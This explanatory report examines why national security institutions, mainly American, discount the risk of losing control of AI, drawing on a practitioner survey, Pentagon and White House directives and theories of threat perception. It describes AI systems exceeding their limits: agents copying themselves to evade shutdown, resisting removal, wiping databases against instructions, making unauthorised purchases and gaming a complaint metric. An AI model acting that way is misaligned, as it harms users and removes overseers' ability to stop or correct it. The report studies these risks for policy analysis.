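# Why national security institutions discount the risk of losing control of AI

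## What loss of control means and what it would be to discount it

Loss of control occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop, contain or reverse what it does. Computer scientists have worried about this since Alan Turing's day, and governments have taken it up in the past few years, as AI systems have begun to carry out long tasks with little supervision. National security institutions (defence ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies and the councils that advise heads of government on security) have an older concern about what a rival state could do with AI. Critics say these institutions discount loss of control, meaning that they give it less weight than its probability and harm warrant. Their explanations include security bureaucracies' organisation around state rivals, the lack of precedent, doubts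 about the science, dependence on AI companies, and careers that reward hawkishness (a readiness to see rivals as hostile and to prefer strength or speed to restraint). The same institutions have taken up climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons accidents, with uneven success, and their record can be used to test these explanations. Most of the public evidence is American.

### Loss of control, misalignment and their neighbours

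Suppose a small firm gives an AI agent access to its email and bank account to chase unpaid bills. The agent starts opening credit lines that nobody approved. The owner cancels its password, but it carries on from a copy on rented servers that she cannot find, so she has lost control of it.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. If a shop tells its chatbot to reduce the number of open complaints and the chatbot closes them all unanswered, the chatbot is misaligned because the instruction was a poor stand-in for what the owner wanted. A system can also be misaligned because it drew the wrong general lesson from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored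 it and went to the old spot.

A misaligned system can remain under control, as when a shopkeeper can switch off a misaligned chatbot. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment with the developers' aims is sufficient for control but not necessary, because other safeguards might contain an unaligned system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, are less sure that alignment is sufficient. They expect that "pure malfunctions", faults with no wrong goal behind them, could still cause a loss of control after researchers had solved alignment. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a system that "robustly" pursues its developers' aims can also break down.

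Definitions of loss of control vary. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines it as an operator no longer being able to prevent, constrain or revert what the system does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a stricter definition, under which systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires only that humans have lost the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that, read literally, the European definition would include a coding system that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions, even though its users easily regained control. A security agency could therefore report several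 losses of control under one definition and none under another. A former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls the term "quite slippery", and Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers rarely establish what control is before discussing its loss. They add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level.

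That last point helps distinguish loss of control from theft, misuse and ordinary malfunction. If someone steals a model by copying its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, the thief controls it instead of the developer. A person is also in control when a system is misused, since it helps with a cyberattack because someone told it to. In an ordinary malfunction, nobody directs the system to go wrong, but the operator can correct the fault, as when a user deletes a quotation that a chatbot invented.

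Misuse can lead to loss of control. For example, someone could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that such systems ought to be free. The same capability can also contribute to both risks. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit serious software flaws, to selected defenders. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) objected that policymakers were viewing the model in terms of misuse when they should have been thinking about loss of control.

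Control can also be lost more slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both cases in which people passively cede control and cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. Passive loss is hard to describe in terms of authorised limits, because a system may never exceed its limits even after people have handed their decisions to it. Uuk and colleagues leave passive loss out of their assessment, and most of the argument about security institutions concerns active loss.

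### Degrees of loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and her colleagues at Apollo, sorts outcomes instead of definitions. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 described an outcome concretely enough for the team to estimate its cost. They placed those 12 on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and used the results to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

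Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain easily. Examples are the wiped database and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without consent when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and the system resists removal even after engineers take the affected machines offline. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, with human extinction as the main example. Eight of the 12 priced scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict, and Stix and colleagues accordingly reserve the term "loss of control" for these two degrees.

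The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control comes from American security planning. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security, working with the intelligence community and others, drew up a Strategic National Risk Assessment, which put the threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data at $1 billion in losses. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion. The Apollo team scored each scenario on a logarithmic scale:

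score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

An outcome that costs $550 trillion, the top of the scale, scores 100. The national threshold scores 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71.

The figures are less precise than they look. The team used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so the two axes reflect only one measurement, and any dollar figure for extinction is a convention. The lower threshold is more useful. A defence ministry that ignores Deviation leaves routine faults to engineers, which seems sensible, but one that ignores Bounded loss of control ignores events large enough to count as national emergencies by its own government's standards.

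In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) classifies loss of control by what a government could do about it. If recovery is impossible, only measures taken in advance can help. If recovery is possible but extremely costly, he distinguishes adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones, such as many systems interacting faster than anyone can oversee. The adversarial cases look more like the problems that armed forces train for, although the adversary is not a state.

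### The institutions

In the United States the defence ministry is the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. The intelligence community consists of agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, that collect and analyse information about threats. The National Security Council sits above these institutions and advises the president on integrating "domestic, foreign, and military policies relating to national security". *Trump Releases Memo on Organization of the National Security Council* (Pompilio, 2025) traces this function to the National Security Act of 1947. The council's Principals Committee is a cabinet-level forum where department heads work through policy, usually without the president. There are also civilian bodies that test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and advise on security but do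 not command forces or run spies. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has one team working on control and another that funds research on alignment, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026.

### Three senses of discounting

A rough way to weigh a risk is to multiply its probability by its harm. A five per cent chance of the least costly Apollo scenario gives an expected loss of $1.5 billion. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a five per cent chance of the worst case, which would be much more harmful than that scenario, should make loss of control a security priority.

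An institution can give the risk of losing control of AI too little weight in its beliefs, its priorities or its preparations. Its people may think the risk improbable, or think it real but rank it below, say, a rival's cyber operations. The institution may also have no office responsible for the risk, no budget for work on it and no procedure setting out whom a duty officer should call.

Discounting in provision can occur even when no one in an institution is sceptical of the risk. Suppose every analyst in a ministry puts the chance of a Bounded event this decade at one in ten, but the ministry allocates money by desk, and each desk covers a country or a weapon. Because no desk covers loss of control, the ministry spends nothing on it, even though a survey would find considerable concern among the staff.

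Britain is a milder, real example. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, spoke publicly about future AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" but thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm, and The Independent reported that British spies had begun work on the problem. Three weeks earlier the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had published a study of Britain's readiness for AI emergencies. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes its finding that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". McCallum plainly believed the risk deserved attention, and Britain had made some preparations. But if the think tank was right, the government still lacked the legal powers to act in an emergency.

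Officials may also have formed no belief about the risk, rather than judging it improbable. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis, and concluded that policymakers had a real gap in their knowledge of what loss of control could entail. Two exercises are weak evidence, particularly as the institute was testing a suspicion raised by its own working group. Still, officials who have never thought about the risk might respond to a briefing that would not persuade a convinced sceptic.

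Describing low belief in the risk as discounting assumes that there is a better estimate, and no agreed one exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the views of some experts who find human extinction plausible and others who expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is explicitly not a probability. A general who thinks loss of control is unlikely may therefore hold a defensible view. The claim that institutions discount the risk is easier to defend when it concerns priority and provision, because even a small probability of a Bounded event would justify employing someone to work on it.

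A gap in one institution's budget is not necessarily a mistake either. A navy can do without its own flood-forecasting office when a civilian weather service does the job. The British government has assigned responsibility for the risk of loss of control to UK AISI and to a Central AI Risk Function in the science ministry, and McCallum named the institute alongside MI5 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ as bodies that ought to be thinking about it. Uuk and colleagues give another reason for restraint, which is that regulators with limited resources should not divert them from risks with stronger evidence, but they qualify this heavily. Risks with complicated causes tend to look less well evidenced than simple ones even when the danger is comparable, so a uniform standard of proof would bias the ranking against loss of control.

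Division of labour justifies an institution's inattention to loss of control only if somebody else has both the task and the power to carry it out. Testing a model before release is civilian work. Containing an adversarial system might mean shutting down networks, denying it computing power or, at the extreme, cutting electricity. Gruetzemacher argues that such measures need authorisation at the level of national security, which CAISI could hardly give. A defence ministry can reasonably leave testing to the Commerce Department, but it is making a mistake if nobody has worked out how to respond when the testers report a problem. Donald Trump acknowledged the general difficulty in his January memorandum *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), which says that threats "often do not fit neatly into the categories" of single departments and that competitors and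 adversaries exploit this. Loss of control could fall between departments in the same way, even if no adversary exploits the gap.

### A shared hazard

Loss of control matters to competition between states because it is a shared hazard, a danger that threatens rival states alike and that no adversary intends. Take two states racing to build a system worth V to whichever finishes first. Let p be the chance that the winner loses control of it, and L the cost to each state if that happens. The expected value of winning is then

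(1 − p)V − pL

If p is one in ten and L is five times V, the expected value of the prize falls from V to 0.4V. A government that treats p as zero values the prize at V and will sacrifice too much for speed, for example by skipping tests that would have lowered p. The loser of the race also bears the expected harm, pL.

This reasoning applies best to Strict loss of control. Stix and colleagues note that it could begin in one country and would reach all of them, so every state has a selfish interest in the others' precautions. A Bounded event might stay within the country that deployed the system. That country would then bear most of the damage, and its rival might even benefit.

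Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, observes that the United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and suggests that governance may not be able to advance quickly until there is a crisis, possibly a loss of control. The arithmetic does not imply that either country should slow down alone. If its rival would build an equally dangerous system a few months later, a state that holds back gives up V and may reduce the overall danger very little. Even so, that state would gain from making its rival's system safer, because in a Strict event it suffers L whichever side's system escapes.

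## What practitioners believe and what their institutions do

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest public evidence on what national security practitioners think about loss of control. It reports a confidential survey of 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside experts, most of whom see a real chance that AI will escape human control within ten years. These answers make it hard to argue that the whole profession dismisses the risk. American policy documents from the same year are a better place to look for discounting, because they record what leaders told their institutions to do.

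### What the respondents expect

The Institute for Security and Technology sent 350 survey invitations and collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the 111 people who completed the survey, 87 per cent serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of these had worked in the Department of Defense, a third in the Executive Office of the President, and a fifth in the intelligence community. Retired generals and former under secretaries took part. The institute promised confidentiality, so respondents could disagree with their departments at little risk.

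The median respondent put the probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent and clustered at both ends of that range, so few respondents may hold the median view. The median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain was 2032. Respondents split evenly, 39 per cent to 39 per cent, on whether reliable warning signs would come first.

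The phrase "outside human control" is as open to interpretation as the published definitions of loss of control. The answers about catastrophe suggest that many respondents had something survivable in mind. Only 26 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills over ten million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below one per cent. Estimates were much lower for catastrophe than for loss of control, even though the catastrophe question covered a longer period and included deaths from deliberate misuse. Respondents apparently consider Deviation or Bounded loss of control far more likely than Strict loss of control.

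The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About a quarter of respondents said they were too uncertain to name a limit. Among the 56 people who gave specific answers on both the risk and the limit, 45 per cent put the risk above their limit, 16 per cent put it in the same range and 39 per cent put it below. The institute has publicised the first two groups as a combined 61 per cent. Its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), attributes the view that the risk meets or exceeds the limit to "a majority of national security experts", but 61 per cent of 56 is 34 people, less than a third of the sample. The result still matters because about 25 practitioners think the United States is pursuing AI leadership at a risk they consider unacceptable.

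### What the respondents rank first

Seventy-two per cent of respondents named adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, as one of the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Automated disinformation came next at 51 per cent. Security flaws in AI systems and "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" tied at 39 per cent. Ceding agency is the passive form of loss of control, so the figure does not measure how many respondents worry about a system that actively resists its operators.

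The difference between 72 and 39 per cent does not necessarily mean that respondents discount the risk when they set priorities. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at one in three can, without contradiction, rank misuse higher if she thinks it is more likely, more imminent or more damaging. Judging her ranking a mistake would require her estimates of probability and harm for both threats. The format also forced respondents to choose, so the 39 per cent excludes anyone whose fourth-greatest worry was ceding agency.

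Respondents ranked control much higher when asked about military operations. Their leading worry about integrating AI into the armed forces, which 62 per cent placed in their top three, was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human command could handle. This ranked above the worry that adversaries' AI would erode American superiority. Ninety-six per cent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Of the 42 people who answered an optional section on cybersecurity, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace, and about a quarter were not confident or thought it might be impossible. Military officers spend their careers on command and control, and they may recognise the danger more readily when it is described as a failure of command, so the low ranking for ceding agency could partly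 reflect how that risk was worded.

On the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, 38 per cent favoured a balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed towards caution, although the gap between safety and speed is about three people. The lack of enthusiasm for an all-out race is more striking. Only two per cent wanted to prioritise speed strongly, and only ten per cent would give priority to systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous.

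In their written answers, respondents complained that no threshold or procedure exists for turning a warning sign into a decision. One expected safety to keep taking "a back seat" to rapid deployment. The report is less clear about how many respondents worry about misalignment. In one passage it says that "most" think the security community takes misalignment and the erosion of oversight too lightly, but in another it attributes such concerns to "a smaller but insistent group". Among the dissenters, one thought that leaders had focused so much on risk that they were holding back innovation, and several rejected human-level AI as a basis for policy.

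### How far the sample can be trusted

The institute found respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. As a result, 93 per cent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent worked on the risks or opportunities of AI in their jobs. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies employ many logistics officers, Russia analysts and others who rarely think about AI, and these people had little chance of taking part. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey financially, also published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its support is a reason to want a replication with a different funder, though it does not show that anyone slanted the questions.

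Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede in their section on limitations that the sample probably over-represents people who regard AI as an important policy issue. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write that the sample size was meant to prevent bias in either direction, but size cannot do that, because a thousand people from the same networks would lean the same way as a hundred.

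In the worst case, all 239 invited people who did not complete the survey would have given a probability below 10 per cent. Assuming all 111 respondents answered the question about control, the share giving 10 per cent or more would then fall from 87 per cent to about 28 per cent. The true figure for everyone invited is presumably between these two, and the figure for the whole profession is unknown. The survey is good evidence that a sizeable number of experienced people take loss of control seriously, but it cannot establish that they are typical.

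The 87 per cent with government service include people who have left. Former officials no longer have a budget to defend or a minister to please, and they may have become interested in AI risk only after leaving. If the worried respondents are mostly former officials, some of the apparent gap between practitioners and their institutions is a gap between people outside government and people still in it. A breakdown by current employment would help settle this.

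The survey closed just before the public learned of the July incidents, in which AI models broke out of the limits of their tests and acted against real systems. This makes the answers more credible in one respect, because respondents were not reacting to the headlines. A repeat survey might well find more concern.

Shanahan and Reiner conclude that practitioners have largely reached the right verdict and that their institutions have failed to act on it, which they call the "gap between judgment and action". However, the survey measures only judgment, including the respondents' low opinion of official preparations. Evidence about action has to come from what governments have ordered, funded and enacted.

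### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy, a six-page memorandum from the secretary to senior commanders and officials. The most quoted sentence in this debate appears under the heading "Speed Wins", where the secretary tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

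The strategy does not define alignment. Because the document is about bureaucratic obstacles, the word could conceivably refer to agreement among offices, but most readers have taken it to mean the alignment of AI systems. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* uses this meaning and reports that a Navy strategy adopts the same trade-off. On that reading, the secretary accepts that misaligned systems are dangerous but ranks that danger below the danger of delay. If he is discounting the risk, he is doing so by giving it lower priority, not by doubting that it exists.

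The secretary doesn't distinguish between uses of AI, though his ranking of the risks could be right for some of them. If a system drafts routine letters badly, a clerk can correct them, and months of extra testing might do more harm than the errors. But the same strategy launches Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a system that exceeds its limits could do far more damage. The secretary estimates neither risk, and the public text describes no level of misalignment that would be too high.

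His orders follow from the ranking. Vendors must be able to deliver their latest models for use within 30 days of public release, which becomes a primary procurement criterion. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Officials must remove "blockers" in several processes, including test and evaluation, and must approach risk trade-offs as if the country were at war. The strategy does not specify whether this means faster tests or fewer tests. About three-quarters of the survey's respondents rated model testing as an effective way to reduce catastrophic AI risk, a higher share than for any other measure listed.

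The strategy's measures of success also favour deployment. The secretary wants monthly reports on how quickly his main projects are deployed, and he wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it contributes to missions. He does not ask how often systems exceed their authority or operators have trouble stopping them. A programme manager who spends two months making an agent easier to shut down will therefore look slow on the first measure and gain nothing directly on the others. According to The Decoder, daily users of the department's generative AI platform rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

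The public text of the strategy does not mention loss of control. According to the strategy, its classified annex contains special initiatives that the department will also accelerate. The annex may also contain safeguards, but that description gives little reason to expect them.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

Five months later, Donald Trump signed a directive with more emphasis on control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. Its main aim is faster adoption of AI, but it also requires these institutions to ensure that every system they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

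Two of these terms come close to the subject of this report. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action, which is roughly what operators lack after a loss of control. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which resembles alignment. Trump orders agencies to prioritise research on both, and the defence secretary and intelligence chiefs have 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. Agencies must also revise their policies to agree with the memorandum, so the Pentagon ought to revise its January sentence if it permits systems that fail the June standard. These orders are evidence against the charge that the US government ignores the problem.

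The memorandum is weaker on what should happen when control fails. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, whether caused by a malfunction or an attack. An agent that copies itself to outside servers and keeps working towards a goal nobody gave it may be performing very well, so it fits the definition poorly. The published orders never use the term after defining it. A separate order calls for a joint strategy on AI risk management, which could in principle include a plan for containing such an agent. Its stated purpose, however, is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. These are the traditional aims of information security, and keeping systems available does not address the risk that nobody can switch one off.

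Trump is more specific about control when it means preventing outside interference. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which American forces depend. This makes military sense, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon in wartime. But it also removes one possible means of containment, because a developer that detected dangerous behaviour could not shut the system down on its own. The government would need its own way to shut the system down, and someone with the authority and knowledge to use it.

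Trump's memorandum also orders the director of national intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. That order could cover a loss of control in a Chinese laboratory, but it would not cover one in an American laboratory. The provisions on American AI companies concern protection against theft and attack. The memorandum makes several officials responsible for parts of the problem, but none of them responsible for the whole. In Britain, by contrast, named civilian bodies are responsible for the risk of losing control, and the head of MI5 has spoken publicly about it.

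It also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's October 2024 directive on the same subject, and the guidance agencies had issued under it. The old guidance ended immediately, but officials had 90 days to write a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties and privacy. The complaint is serious, but it concerns how the government might use AI that obeys it, not the risk of losing control of AI.

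A classified annex was due within 90 days here too. A government might reasonably keep its plans to contain a hostile AI system secret, so their absence from the public text does not prove that none exist. But containing a system that had spread through commercial networks would involve cloud companies, telephone operators and perhaps electricity suppliers, whose staff would need to see a plan to follow it. Survey respondents, including some who have held senior posts on the National Security Council staff, also said they knew of no mechanism for acting on a warning.

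### Congress and the defence budget

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 set up an AI Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon and a standard framework for assessing AI models. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention both only briefly and think that they, like the administration's orders, put removing barriers to adoption ahead of new restrictions. That may be too harsh. A standing committee at least gives officials a place where they could raise concerns about loss of control, and a common framework could help to reveal dangerous behaviour before models are deployed. Whether these benefits appear will depend on who runs the committee and the framework, and what they ask for.

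Legislators have since concentrated on keeping humans in charge of particular decisions. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language for the fiscal 2027 act that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, as nearly all the survey's respondents would want. The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. Other bills would require human authority over autonomous weapons. Such rules limit what a system is authorised to do, and they reduce the harm a faulty system can cause, because an AI with no access to launch controls cannot misuse them. But they do not give operators a way to stop a system that breaks the rules.

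Spending proposals are a rough guide to priorities. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production. Trump's memorandum makes research on controllability a priority but gives no amount for it and leaves it subject to available funds. Research teams cost far less than data centres, so a modest budget line assigned to a named office would be enough to show that the priority was real.

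The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* attributes its recommendations to the threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries", and names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This is to be expected in a bill that funds missiles and ships, but it means that an official who wanted money to contain an American company's runaway AI system would have to argue for it on other grounds.

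The fiscal 2027 authorisation act might yet change the picture. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version that the full House had passed with one from the Senate committee. The midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the act's future as uncertain and politically complicated. Congress had still not completed it at the start of December. The AI issue that gained ground during the final negotiations was chip exports to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties were pressing to use the bill to tighten export controls on AI chips, after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with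 a suspected Chinese intelligence asset fuelled criticism of how the administration polices chip sales to China.

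## How security bureaucracies are organised around rivals

An official who wants money to contain a runaway AI system runs into difficulty long before the budget round, because security institutions tend to start by asking who wants to harm them. The American political scientist J. David Singer reduced this habit to a formula in 1958:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer's formula for perceived threat multiplies estimated capability by estimated intent. British nuclear submarines could destroy Washington, but they do not alarm American officials, who put Britain's intent to attack at zero. A North Korean missile test does alarm them, because they put both capability and intent well above zero. The formula suits Singer's subject, which was how hostile governments perceive each other's weapons, but it suits shared hazards badly because nobody intends them. An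 AI accident with a one in ten chance of costing $30 billion has an expected loss of $3 billion, but under Singer's formula the threat is zero.

A misaligned AI system may pursue a goal, hide what it is doing and resist shutdown, behaviour that resembles hostile intent. But intelligence analysts usually judge intent from leaders' speeches, alliances and past conduct, and they look for it in governments and armed groups. If a well-meaning company built the system, analysts would find no hostile intent in the usual places.

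### From a list of threats to desks, plans and budgets

Judgements about intent shape the rest of an institution's work. Political leaders and senior officials turn their view of the main threats into collection priorities, which determine the targets of satellites, intercepts and informants. Agencies hire analysts to interpret the intelligence and assign many of them to desks that each cover a country or region. Military planners use the analysts' reports to write war plans against particular opponents, and commanders cite the plans when they ask for ships, missiles and staff. An office that already has reports and plans then has an advantage when leaders next set priorities.

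A hazard without an adversary gives intelligence agencies no target to collect on, so they produce few reports about it. Without reports, there is little reason to create a desk to follow the hazard, planners have nothing to plan against, and budget officers have no request to consider. A ministry can therefore neglect a hazard even when most of its staff are worried about it.

Rovner (2021), in *Think Small*, writes that the architects of American intelligence designed a bureaucracy to watch the Soviet Union, assess its conventional and nuclear forces and search for signs of attack. After the Cold War the agencies turned to terrorism and to supporting military operations. Even with a very large budget, they cannot cover everything. According to *Rethinking Concept of Global* (2015), China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, terrorism and weapons proliferation typically take a disproportionate share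 of investment, partly because policymakers give them priority and partly because they are difficult subjects. Many other issues get far less. The Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy, quoted in a RAND study of whether rivals can cooperate on global problems, named competition between states, "not terrorism", as its primary concern.

An article in Fortune (2017) argues that there is "no such thing as blanket deterrence" and that a government has to deter a specific adversary from a specific action. For example, the United States cannot deter Russia in general, but it can plan to deter Vladimir Putin from seizing Estonia in a lightning strike. It is hard to see what punishment would deter an AI system with no territory, population or reputation to lose.

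Security institutions do change. According to Rovner, the US intelligence community carried out its largest reorganisation in decades after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Rethinking “Alternative Analysis” to Address Transnational Threats* (Fishbein and Treverton, 2004), a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, suggested ways to adapt analysts' working culture to terrorism, weapons proliferation and organised crime. But terrorists, smugglers and gangs all have intentions, so analysts could still ask who was planning what. Trump's June 2026 order to collect intelligence on threatening foreign AI similarly gives the agencies a new subject but keeps a foreign target. All this evidence is American, and states with fewer rivals to watch may organise themselves differently.

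### Threats without threateners

*Threats Without Threateners*, a RAND paper by Treverton, Nemeth and Srinivasan (2012), gave a name to hazards of this kind. It examined climate change, water scarcity and pandemics, and observed that much of the damage comes from people who pursue their own interests and wish nobody harm. People burn fuel, draw water or take a flight, and everyone bears the harm. The paper places hazards on a spectrum from directed threats to threats without threateners. A pandemic, for instance, could begin in nature or with an enemy.

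Treverton and his co-authors also explain why governments handle such hazards badly. Officials struggle to judge how severe the harm will be and when it will come, so it is hard to build a coalition to prevent it. Precautions cost money now and bring uncertain benefits later, and each country would like the others to pay. In their preface, they mention issues so broad that many agencies must take part and, as a result, none is responsible.

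The paper contrasts American ideas of security during the Cold War with those of 2012. In the Cold War, states were the main threat, the danger came from abroad and military force was the main tool. By 2012, according to the paper, the main threat came from non-state groups and failing states, and the list of dangers had grown to include disease, financial contagion and water shortage. This no longer matched official priorities six years later, when the Pentagon again put rival states first. The reversal may show how durable the older organisation was, but China and Russia had also given officials real cause for concern.

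Loss of control partly fits the idea of a threat without a threatener. A company that releases a poorly tested agent to beat a competitor and a ministry that rushes the agent into service both act from self-interest and mean no harm. But unlike a drought, the resulting system may work against the people trying to stop it.

Writers who accept the idea of "actorless" threats usually want security agencies to change. *The Security Threat That Binds Us* (Schoonover, 2021), for example, argues that agencies must adapt to these threats and restructure where necessary. Rovner thinks intelligence agencies should do less about them, because the agencies' advantage lies in stealing secrets and most knowledge about the climate and infectious disease is public. In the 1990s the CIA produced environmental analyses that duplicated the work of academics and the Environmental Protection Agency. Rovner would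 rather have the agencies answer narrow questions that open research cannot, such as what Xi Jinping privately thinks of an American climate proposal or what a government is hiding about the origin of an outbreak.

Rovner's argument is persuasive for hazards that public science covers well, but less so for frontier AI, because companies hold much of the evidence about how their systems behave. A Chinese laboratory that lost control of a system might conceal the incident for the same reasons governments conceal outbreaks, so discovering it would be proper work for spies by Rovner's own test. His test is less useful for an incident at an American laboratory, where the secrets belong to a domestic company and the law restricts what US foreign intelligence agencies may collect.

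### Securitization and great-power rivalry

Bureaucratic structure is only part of the explanation, because governments can reorganise once they accept that a danger is serious enough. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, two scholars of international relations, developed a theory of how governments come to accept this, a process they called securitization. Someone with standing, perhaps a minister or a general, claims that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, such as the state. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the government can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The process does not require an enemy, so a shared hazard can in principle become a security issue.

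Critics such as Didier Bigo object that the theory puts too much weight on speeches and too little on the daily routines of security professionals. The objection has some force here. The MI5 chief's speech on AI, for example, officially recognised the danger but gave nobody new powers to deal with it.

No single government can accept, on everyone's behalf, a claim that something threatens all of humanity. Buzan and Wæver called security claims on a scale larger than the state "macrosecuritization", and the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why they so often fail. His dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, finds that relations among the great powers are the central factor. States can take extraordinary action against such a danger when the great powers reach a consensus, but the attempt tends to fail when those powers are rivals.

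There is no world government, so action on AI risk is left to the most powerful states. If those states are rivals, each puts its own survival first and suspects that the other's proposals conceal an advantage. In 1946, for example, the United States presented the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, under which it would give up its bombs only after controls were in place. Soviet leaders, who had no bombs yet, saw the plan as a scheme to preserve the American monopoly and rejected it. A proposal from Washington or Beijing to inspect the world's AI laboratories could meet the same suspicion.

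In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) advocated a security policy centred on the survival of humanity. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he argued that states now depend on one another for survival, which calls the primacy of national security into question.

Rivalry cannot be a complete explanation, though, because the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, during the Cold War. Sears could attribute the treaties to a consensus on those particular dangers, but that explanation is circular if the main evidence of the consensus is the treaties themselves.

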